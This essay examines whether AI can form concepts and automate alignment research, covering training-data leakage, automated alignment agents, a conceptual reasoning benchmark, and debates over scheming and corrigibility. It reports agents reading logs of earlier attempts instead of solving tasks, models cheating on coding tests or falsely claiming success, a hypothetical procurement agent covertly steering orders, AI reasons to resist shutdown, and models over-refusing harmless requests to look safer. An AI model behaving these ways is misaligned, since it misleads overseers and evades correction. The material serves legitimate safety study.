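Filtering text by date is harder than it sounds. An early version of talkie, with a cutoff at the end of 1930, knew that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and could name some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Levine and colleagues describe how such knowledge gets in:

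- Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.
- Old pages need transcribing. Modern AI systems for reading scans are more accurate than the older software, but they sometimes insert modern facts. The older software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output gets only 30% of the benefit of human transcriptions.
- Turning a model into a conversation partner requires feedback. For talkie this came from Claude, which graded its answers and supplied practice conversations. A smaller version came out of this training writing in the style of modern web lists.

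According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model also contains some later text, so he trained another without it.

To check whether text from after a model's cutoff leaked into its training data, researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to descriptions of events from each year and see whether it falls after the cutoff. They can also ask the model about later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does both with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 points to a leak, but a wrong answer does not prove that the training data contains nothing about it.

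These checks have also found the opposite error, in which a model has too little text from the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff at 1840, whose surprise begins to rise before that year. Much of its text comes from court chronicles that end in 1820, because officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. The training text of a model with a cutoff of 1905 may likewise include little of the physics of 1904, when the most useful clues appeared. If so, the model's failure would show only that its training text lacked those clues.

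### Tests with less to leak

A test can avoid old text by using a cutoff date after the model's training ended. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had systems built on GPT-4.1 pose research questions in astronomy as of various dates, and checked the questions against later papers. Only the last cutoff fell after GPT-4.1's training ended, so if the simplest system had been drawing on later papers seen in training, its score should have dropped there. Instead, later papers answered 16.0% of its questions from that cutoff, compared with 14.7% from the earlier ones.

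That system did poorly on a measure closer to reframing. Only 2 of its 200 questions involved a premise that later research refuted, and both came from the earliest cutoff, 2010, whose reversals the model had certainly read about. Another system started from pairs of published abstracts in tension with each other, and about 10% of its questions involved such a premise, including after the model's training ended. Starting from contradictions therefore seems to help a model find questions that matter, although the model may have already read early papers that resolved some of them.

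*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can invent a simple theory of each. Because the worlds are newly invented, the answers can't be in the training text. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, would judge such theories by their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as by their predictions. Answers can still leak during the test. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, runs benchmarks of this kind and found that agents sometimes looked for the logs of earlier attempts, when they could reach them, instead of working out the rules.

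The designer of an artificial world also gives it a simple law and chooses which measurements the agent can take. In the real world, there is no guarantee of a simple law or of suitable measurements. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that if AI systems did well in artificial worlds and on historical discoveries but produced nothing comparable in physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test.

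### Separating the search from what people supplied

Programs like FERMAT and the homology system lack a control that would be easy to run. Aggarwal and colleagues could give lists of triangles, and nothing else, to ten programmers who know nothing about the target, and ask each to choose what the system measures. If b₁ emerged from most of the ten versions, the objection would be much weaker. If it emerged only from versions that measured ranks and nullities, most of the concept was in the input. They could also test whether the agents add anything by comparing them with a program that lists every short formula and ranks the formulas by the same proof score.

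The obvious test for FERMAT is whether a measure learned on the number theory list works, unchanged, in another area whose list came from people who had never seen the measure. For the finite field of 27 elements, it would have to beat HR's comprehensibility score, which got 5.4 items. The code is public, so anyone could try this.

For relativity, somebody could train otherwise identical models with cutoffs of 1900, 1904, 1906 and 1911. Models with later cutoffs should be more likely to discover the theory because their training data contains more clues, so if all of them do equally well, the answer was probably in the data. Judges should grade every answer rather than pick the best. The questions should also include cases in which the old theory was right, such as Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit, so that a model cannot score well by always proposing a new theory.

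The main difficulty is training a large enough model on historical text alone. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of such text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Training on computer-checked proofs could improve its reasoning without exposing it to modern prose, though modern people would still choose the problems. If such a model with a 1906 cutoff arrived at the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, that would be strong evidence that AI can form concepts. If it failed, sceptics could conclude little about the much more capable models of 2026.

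## How AI performs on alignment work with and without a way to check answers

Models trained only on old text are too weak to provide much evidence, but researchers have tested the stronger models of 2026 on current alignment problems. In empirical alignment research, researchers can check an answer by experiment, for example by measuring how often a model lies before and after a change to its training. Conceptual alignment research deals with questions such as what should count as lying when nobody can see a system's beliefs directly. AI does far better on the empirical work, partly because people have already done the conceptual work behind it.

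### Ten failures that people had already defined

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures in small open models. They chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. These included deception, power seeking, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with something harmful) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text a model processes).

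The definition of deception shows how much conceptual work was done before the agents started. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying or wrong. MASK, a benchmark from 2025, separates the two by first eliciting the model's belief without pressure. It then counts an answer given under pressure as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Without this distinction, an agent could have reduced "deception" by teaching the model more facts. Chen and colleagues gave their agents ready-made definitions like this one, with three to five benchmarks for most failures, the model's current score on each benchmark, and a hint about how to raise it.

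Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent repeated this cycle:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
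3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents.

The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored 0.

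### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also ran audits, in which another model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and rates the worst of it from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The longer account on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives some of these ratings.

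| What the agents worked on | Untrained model | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, model with 2 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection, 2 billion | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Ten failures at once, 32 billion | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Ten failures at once, 72 billion | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The agents nearly eliminated one failure but only partly reduced the others. Their best method for sycophancy closed only 26% of the gap. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

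The improvements carried over to new tests only because the agents had several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 12%. They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark, and none of the winning methods improved the average result on the tests its team had not seen. A single benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for the concept it is meant to measure. A person who picks a varied set of benchmarks is giving the agents much of the definition of "prompt injection".

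Training also seems to have made the models worse at following instructions. Their instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single fall is statistically significant, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance. General-knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases, and school mathematics scores did so in seven. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered any of these scores, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a fall of up to about 11 points could pass. A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, one method scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

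### What people's ideas added

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not test or revise their ideas. They see the work as a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

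Starting from a person's idea did not help the agents either, since they did about equally well in 30 runs with one and 30 without. On jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas tried more varied methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

Agents left to themselves mostly followed the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues then ran two more teams that could test a method only if an AI judge found it surprising. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In the audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Models seem able to depart from the literature when required to, which is weak evidence against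 the view that they only recombine familiar ideas, though the judge of novelty was itself a model.

The agent's best method against deception contains a small new distinction of the kind that proofs also need. Training a model to keep to its belief whatever the prompt says can also teach it to ignore harmless additions, such as a request for a certain format. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true or false, and trained the model to go along with the true statement and correct the false one. The best human idea had the same core and also included examples in which the prompt pushed the model towards the truth, so the agent's version was a refinement.

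The study found that removing human guidance about methods made no difference. People still supplied the definitions in every run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, agents have nothing to improve when a failure is new or rare, because no benchmark exists for it. Recognising such a failure and saying what its instances have in common would be concept formation.

### Slow progress on fuzzy tasks

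Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes the same divide at Anthropic, where he works on alignment. He lists several areas where his colleagues can measure progress. One is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that people cannot fully judge unaided. For example, when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, researchers can calculate how much of the gap between the two a method recovers, much as Chen and colleagues do with benchmarks. They can also use automated audits to measure how well a released model behaves.

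Fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, and people's judgement of the results may also be unreliable. Leike writes that "we haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", although his team's research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labelled answers do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that work by improving a model's reasoning would help little.

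He does not think this rules out automating alignment research. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a detailed rubric, letting the models optimise against it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat. This approach depends on how well a rubric can stand in for a right answer, which a group of researchers has since tried to find out for philosophical argument.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

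In August 2026 Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published an index of how well models reason about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, built it with Anthropic from three benchmarks:

- **LMCA (60% of the index)** asks models to rate arguments against a position, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI risk. It has 560 positions and 1,461 arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings match those of human experts.
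- **ACCoRD (20%)** tests consistency. If one copy of a model gives a probability for A, another copy should not give a higher one for "A and B". The index uses 567 constraints that people have checked.
- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody can predict what the model will do, or in which it deals with copies of itself.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DTBench's scored questions have objectively correct answers, and its 130 questions about what a model would choose do not count toward the score. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. You may also take an open box containing $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory, which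 treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, values taking only the closed box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the scored questions right, so models are close to perfect on the most easily checked part of the index.

The questions in LMCA have no agreed answers, but Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) think people can agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 for overall quality and for six other features, including how central the point under attack is, how successful the attack is, and whether the objection's claims are correct.

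One position claims to derive an "ought" from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the second premise brings in the "ought", since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. Another objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", fails because reporting a belief does not endorse it. Three experts gave the first objection overall ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1, and the second 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the second 0.9.

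Cooper and colleagues combine such differences into a single distance. Half the weight goes to the overall rating, a fifth to centrality multiplied by strength, and the rest to the remaining features. For the tempting objection, Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on centrality multiplied by strength, and 1 on correctness, and agreed with her on everything else. The distance is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The table shows average distances from her ratings on an earlier version of the dataset.

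| Rater | Average distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.21 |
| Three human experts, each on 103 to 209 arguments | 0.14 to 0.16 |

In 2025, the best model was clearly worse than each of the three experts. The comparison is fair because GPT-5 scored about the same on the arguments that the experts had rated.

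How closely a model matches one person's ratings matters only if her ratings are good. In a test on 52 arguments, four to six experts rated each one independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Only three large disagreements remained. On one argument, the experts largely agreed about its strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This is fairly good evidence that such ratings measure more than taste. But the raters were few and worked closely together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results. A model may also score well by guessing who wrote an argument, because most of the model-written objections are weak and the long ones written by the researchers are nearly always strong.

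The highest index score on 10 August 2026 was 73.6 out of 100, by Claude Opus 5. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Epoch AI describes the LMCA score as the correlation with the experts' average rating, times 100. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on LMCA, so the realistic maximum for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. DTBench can contribute at most 20 points, so Opus 5 earned at least 53.6 of the 71 points realistically available on the other two benchmarks. It also beat Fable 5, the stronger model on many other tests, although Fable 5 refused some questions and Opus 5's answers were used for those.

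LMCA also allows a partial check of Leike's guess that fuzzy tasks do not benefit from reasoning. Consistent with that guess, letting 2025 models reason at length before rating an argument made little difference and sometimes made their ratings worse. But on the 52 shared arguments, Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.12 from the group's final average, and her rechecked ratings were 0.08 from it, so reasoning does help with this task, at least when a person does it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code and that the skill does not carry over. If they are right, the obstacle is the training, not the task. Training models to reason better about such arguments is hard with this dataset because, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* points out, it records the experts' ratings but few of their reasons.

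### Judging an argument and producing a concept

Cooper and colleagues say the main gap in the index is that it measures only how well models judge arguments. They hope to add a measure of how well models produce them. They have already tried asking one model for a new objection and a second model to rate it, after showing the second model existing objections and their ratings. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate.

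Even that would not test concept formation. In the history of encryption, somebody had to see that hiding a message is not enough if an eavesdropper can guess it and check the guess. That is an objection, and LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good one. Goldwasser and Micali then had to define semantic security, which no objection to the old standard contains. The index is therefore relevant to noticing that a question is at fault, but much less to proposing a better one. This still matters, since noticing took longest for both the quintic and encryption, but LMCA doesn't test whether a model can come up with an objection itself, as Lagrange had to.

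A system could generate thousands of definitions and keep the ones that a good judge accepts, but this works only if enough of the candidates are good. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good definitions and rejects 95% of bad ones. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is good, the judge will accept about 500 bad ones for every good one. If 1 in 20 is good, half of what it accepts will be good. The judge's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the generator, which the index does not measure.

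Definitions are also harder to judge than objections. An expert can usually rate an objection in 5 to 15 minutes, because the position it responds to is already stated. The worth of a definition can take decades to become clear, as it did with Grassmann's. A model may also use a concept differently when it writes than when it judges. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring this by having a model write something that relies on a concept, then evaluate its own output, and recording how often its use of the concept agrees with its evaluation.

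The *AI Philosophy Competition* does test production. It asked for original philosophical essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how the entrant made each one. Its judges, who include the philosopher David Chalmers, will announce results at the end of January 2027. The contest may turn up a good new idea, but it will be harder to tell how much of it came from the AI, because the rules allow some human guidance and the judges will not compare the essays with human ones.

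Judges' standards may shift as well. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a three-year study of 16 philosophers who assessed anonymous philosophical answers. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they set sharper limits on what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Mathematicians similarly narrowed "polyhedron" to exclude the picture frame. The philosophers may have changed their standard unfairly, or they may have realised from the answers that competence was never what they valued. Either way, a test that runs for years needs its standard written down at the start.

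### A test that would score definitions

First Proof's organisers had no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI finds definitions in mathematics, and alignment has no proofs to check answers with. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that new reasoning tests will have to give up something, such as easy grading or short tasks. A test of concept formation would probably need tasks that are both long and hard to grade.

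The study by Chen and colleagues suggests how to build one. Researchers could collect several thousand transcripts in which new models misbehave in ways that no existing benchmark covers. AI systems and human researchers would each have a week to propose a new kind of failure, with a definition of at most a page. People who did not know who had written each definition would then check four things:

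1. **Agreement.** Two groups label the same fresh transcripts using only the definition. If it is vague, their labels will differ.
2. **Unity.** One team builds four benchmarks from the definition and another team builds a fifth. Agents then train a model against the first four. If the fifth improves too, the definition probably describes a single kind of behaviour. Training against one benchmark would be too harsh a test, since even prompt injection failed it.
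3. **Prediction.** The failure appears in the next generation of models, in situations that nobody had tried.
4. **Use.** A year later, teams with no connection to the authors are working with the definition.

The set should also include arbitrary groupings of transcripts with plausible names. If these did as well as the proposed definitions, the checks would be worthless. The first two checks would take weeks, so they could give an early answer. If AI definitions did no better than the arbitrary groupings while human ones did, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If the AI definitions matched the human ones, it would be hard to argue that AI can only improve scores that people have designed.

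Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of each generation of AI systems from what people knew about the previous one. This is close to the third check, and researchers could start now because the failures of past generations are already known. They would have to keep later text out of the training data, as in the tests on relativity.

Some alignment concepts have no transcripts to label. One example is a definition of what it would mean for people to stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Only the last of the four checks would apply to it directly, and people might use the definition for a year only because it was fashionable.

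## Whether the conceptual part of alignment research can be handed to AI

Alignment researchers often use ideas such as staying in control without agreeing on what they mean. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether "agency" is a good way to think about AI and, if so, what the word means. If AI is to take over the whole field, it will have to answer questions like these, and people will have to recognise a good answer.

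### Scheming and accepting correction

Researchers worry that an AI system might scheme, but they define the word differently. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as scheming if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's narrower 2023 definition, which covers only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later.

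Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a company secretly steers orders to one supplier for months, but has no interest in power. It is scheming by the wider definition but not by the narrower one. If auditors examined 1,000 agents and found 30 like this and 2 that were hiding plans to gain power, the rate of scheming would be 3.2% by the wider definition and 0.2% by the narrower one. A company that had promised not to release a model with a rate above 1% could release this one only under the narrower definition.

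More auditing would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which one to use. An experiment could help a little, for instance by showing that agents that steer orders also tend to seek power later. But researchers want the definition for future systems that could really take power, and nobody can safely give such systems the chance to take it to see which definition identifies the dangerous ones.

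Applying the wider definition also takes judgement, because Bowkis and colleagues allow that an agent may misbehave in isolated cases without scheming. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. We can't tell from either percentage whether the models had a hidden objective.

The meaning of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, is just as unsettled. A system can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, so a system with almost any goal has some reason to resist being switched off. A summary of the field in the online discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* lists the claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural" among the standard problems.

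In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a situation in which an AI would have reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the AI has a plan that is worth either +10 or −10 to people, and it doesn't know which. It can act at once, or it can let a person either approve the plan or switch the AI off. Switching it off is worth 0. The table shows the average value of each choice, as the AI would calculate it.

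| AI's confidence that the plan is good | How often the person judges wrongly | Act at once | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | never | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | never | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.0 | 8.5 |

An AI that thinks its plan is probably good lets the person decide if and only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be. In the last row, it therefore acts without asking. But an off switch matters most when an AI is confident and mistaken, so arguably this AI does not accept correction at all. An AI required to obey every time, however, would also obey a thief who reached the switch. It is also unclear whether a system accepts correction if it always obeys the switch but is very good at talking people out of pressing it.

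A thousand tests in which the system lets people switch it off would not distinguish these possibilities, because it may have been unsure of itself in all of them. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* gives two more reasons why such an AI might not defer. It may not value learning what people want, or it may doubt that it would learn their real preferences.

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that tries to define agents, goals and correction mathematically. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes it as an attempt to understand something in the real world by almost exclusively mathematical methods, while researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". A program such as Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that it is about the right objects.

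### Carlsmith's plan to start with what people can check

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the thinking that produces it. When research aims to raise a number, anybody can see whether the number rose. In most sciences, people judge work by experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work, with no later answer to check it against. By this definition, Einstein's relativity was not conceptual research, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Philosophy and forecasts of the far future are typical examples of conceptual research, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging them.

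His goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would be such an AI. His plan has four steps:

1. Automate empirical alignment research. Experiments on AI models run at computer speed, and researchers can look inside the models. Companies also want to automate similar research for commercial reasons.
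2. Have these automated researchers test methods of scalable oversight on questions whose answers people already know. For example, one could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. One could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who miss them alone find them with an AI's help.
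3. Have them study how AI behaves when it moves from work that people can judge to work that they can't. If people can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, one can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If the skill and honesty carry over, this is some evidence that they will carry over again. Research on reading a model's internal states would add to it.
4. Use the improved methods to decide when to trust AI on conceptual work, then have it do a great deal of it.

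In Carlsmith's view, people could still check such an AI's work, reviewing it as it appears and stepping in only when they see a problem.

The plan would be circular if the early steps needed major conceptual advances that only the finished AI could provide. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't. He suggests that people may not need to make much progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics, and he asks how much of the knowledge behind rockets and nuclear reactors was conceptual in his sense. He answers the objection that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over by arguing that people often predict behaviour in situations they have not seen. For example, before handing Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him.

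The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because people can test a physics AI on physics they already know, but they still lack definitions of scheming and corrigibility. Confidence in Bob also rests partly on long experience with people in general, and nobody has such experience with superintelligences.

Choosing what to measure is another difficulty. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes benchmark design as conceptual work, although in practice it is often the hardest part of empirical research. On that account, the first step depends on people continuing to supply concepts, as they did when agents reduced ten alignment failures that people had already defined. Cotton-Barratt expects experiments to be automated anyway, because this requires much the same abilities as automating research on AI capabilities. He therefore sees more value in working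 out which metrics the agents should optimize.

He also separates alignment research from direct alignment work, such as having AI inspect a particular system's training data to make that system better behaved. Developers may become better at this work than at measuring its results. If so, agents that aim for the best available score could produce a worse system than developers who follow the process they believe in.

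### Two measurements that disagreed

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary experiments already depend on conceptual insight. The reader's example was trying to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to each other. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

Someone who trusted only experiments might suspect a mistake and repeat both measurements, but they would get the same results. They might then try other methods, find that most gave about 10, and conclude that biology is messy. The reader's explanation was that the shorter figure came from timing how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. Scientists had assumed it leaves mainly by reabsorption, but the reader thinks most of it drifts away. The two experiments measured different things, and nobody stated the assumption that hid this because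 it seemed so natural.

If experiments often fail to measure what researchers think they measure, experimental feedback alone will not train a good scientist. Some of the alignment experiments that Carlsmith regards as checkable probably have this problem.

Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science needs a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that his category concerns how claims are checked. If an AI claimed that the chemical drifts away, scientists could test the claim. He added that companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at noticing such things, which would also benefit alignment research.

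The reader answered that this works only when the AI points out a gap, because people can usually check a claim that a paper has overlooked something, but not a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that getting the best suggestions out of an AI is a similar problem in any field, at least if the AI isn't deliberately holding back. The reader roughly agreed, but therefore expected AI to remain poor at ordinary science too until somebody finds better training methods.

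Researchers could partly test how far to trust a model that reports nothing missing from a paper. They could collect 40 papers whose hidden assumptions came to light only after the model's training ended, and ask it what each paper overlooks. If it found 30 of the 40 assumptions, its report that nothing is missing from another paper would be weak evidence. Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of assumption that people eventually noticed.

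### Why people may not see the errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. In their version, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, people deploy the next generation, which then helps assess the one after. The danger is that people could be convinced by an estimate that is badly wrong.

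They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one. Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why people may find an AI's mistakes harder to spot:

1. Training rewards research that human judges approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 90. After training it may make only 15, but 10 of these are the ones that reviewers never noticed. The work has improved a lot, yet the share of mistakes that reviewers catch has fallen from 90% to a third.
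2. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which tells the model under test what is going on.
3. AI may solve alignment problems with arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts.
4. Agents that share training data and network weights tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them means less than agreement between people.

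In the body of the paper they add that agents can produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry.

The fourth reason matters most when people combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate that a new agent is safe but share an unnoticed assumption about how AI behaviour works. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before reading the papers, people think there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a harmless agent always passes and a schemer passes half the time, and the agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

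Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that a schemer passes every test if it is. A schemer would then pass all ten about 20% of the time, and the probability that the agent is scheming is about 17%. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would not change that. One paper that tested the assumption would be more useful than all of them, but somebody has to notice the assumption first.

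Science usually recovers from such errors. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this kind of correction, because people might discover an error in the estimate only after deploying a dangerous system. Their argument applies fully only to systems that could do irreversible harm. Errors about weaker systems will still show up in use, and people can learn from those errors as long as the weaker systems resemble the later ones.

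### The remedies and what they leave open

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. One is to train on a related task that people can score and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design new ones well. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns their flaws. People also can't check that the skill carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

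The other remedy is scalable oversight, which often means breaking a question into parts that are easier to judge. In a debate, for example, two AI systems might argue until their disagreement comes down to one point that a person can decide. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The method must also combine the answers. Existing methods can do this when the parts form a chain of deductions, but not when they are probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers.

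Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that last problem. An agent would periodically write a few new papers meant to contain all the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the new papers would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People would then have far less to read, and the scoring would need no human judgement. But if the originals share a false assumption, new papers that summarize them accurately will repeat it.

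*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every unchallenged safety claim as a possible point of failure. Outside teams would routinely try to break published results, and would earn at least as much credit for this as for a discovery. This would do most to expose a shared assumption if the teams used different models and methods.

### Reports from agent foundations

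Agent foundations is a natural place to look for AI that helps with concepts, because little besides forming them can slow the work down. In the online discussion mentioned above, someone asked in early 2026 how useful current AI was for this work. A researcher answered that a colleague, David Lorell, tries to give tasks to language models at least once a day. According to the researcher, the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact that bore on the problem, and sometimes completed a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

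The researcher later updated the answer, saying that AI had begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically and could run simple experiments well, but that its taste was mediocre. The newest models were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well. When it came to whether they were any better at new theory, the researcher said "Jury's still out".

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), an October post about agents who undermine their own future selves, reports that AI helped substantially with the mathematics. The post extends a toy model its author had published earlier, so here too a person seems to have supplied the starting idea.

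Both reports come from people who chose to write about their work, and the first mostly describes models older than the ones that produced the autumn's proofs. They show that AI in this field could prove things before it was clearly able to choose what to prove, but not how long that gap will last. A plan that relies on AI labour has to allow for three outcomes.

### If AI forms good concepts that people can check

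Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption was hard to find, but once it existed, other cryptographers could see what it required and why RSA in its original form did not meet it. If AI proposed a definition of scheming that researchers could likewise understand and apply, the definition might come with a short argument, classify known cases sensibly, and predict which next-generation agents would misbehave.

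Carlsmith's plan would then work roughly as he describes. People would spend their time reviewing, and the speed of review would limit progress. If 100 qualified people each spent 20 hours a week on it and a definition took 8 hours to assess, they could assess 250 a week. Agents might produce that many in an hour, so another AI would have to choose which ones people saw, and its taste would matter as much as that of the agents that wrote them.

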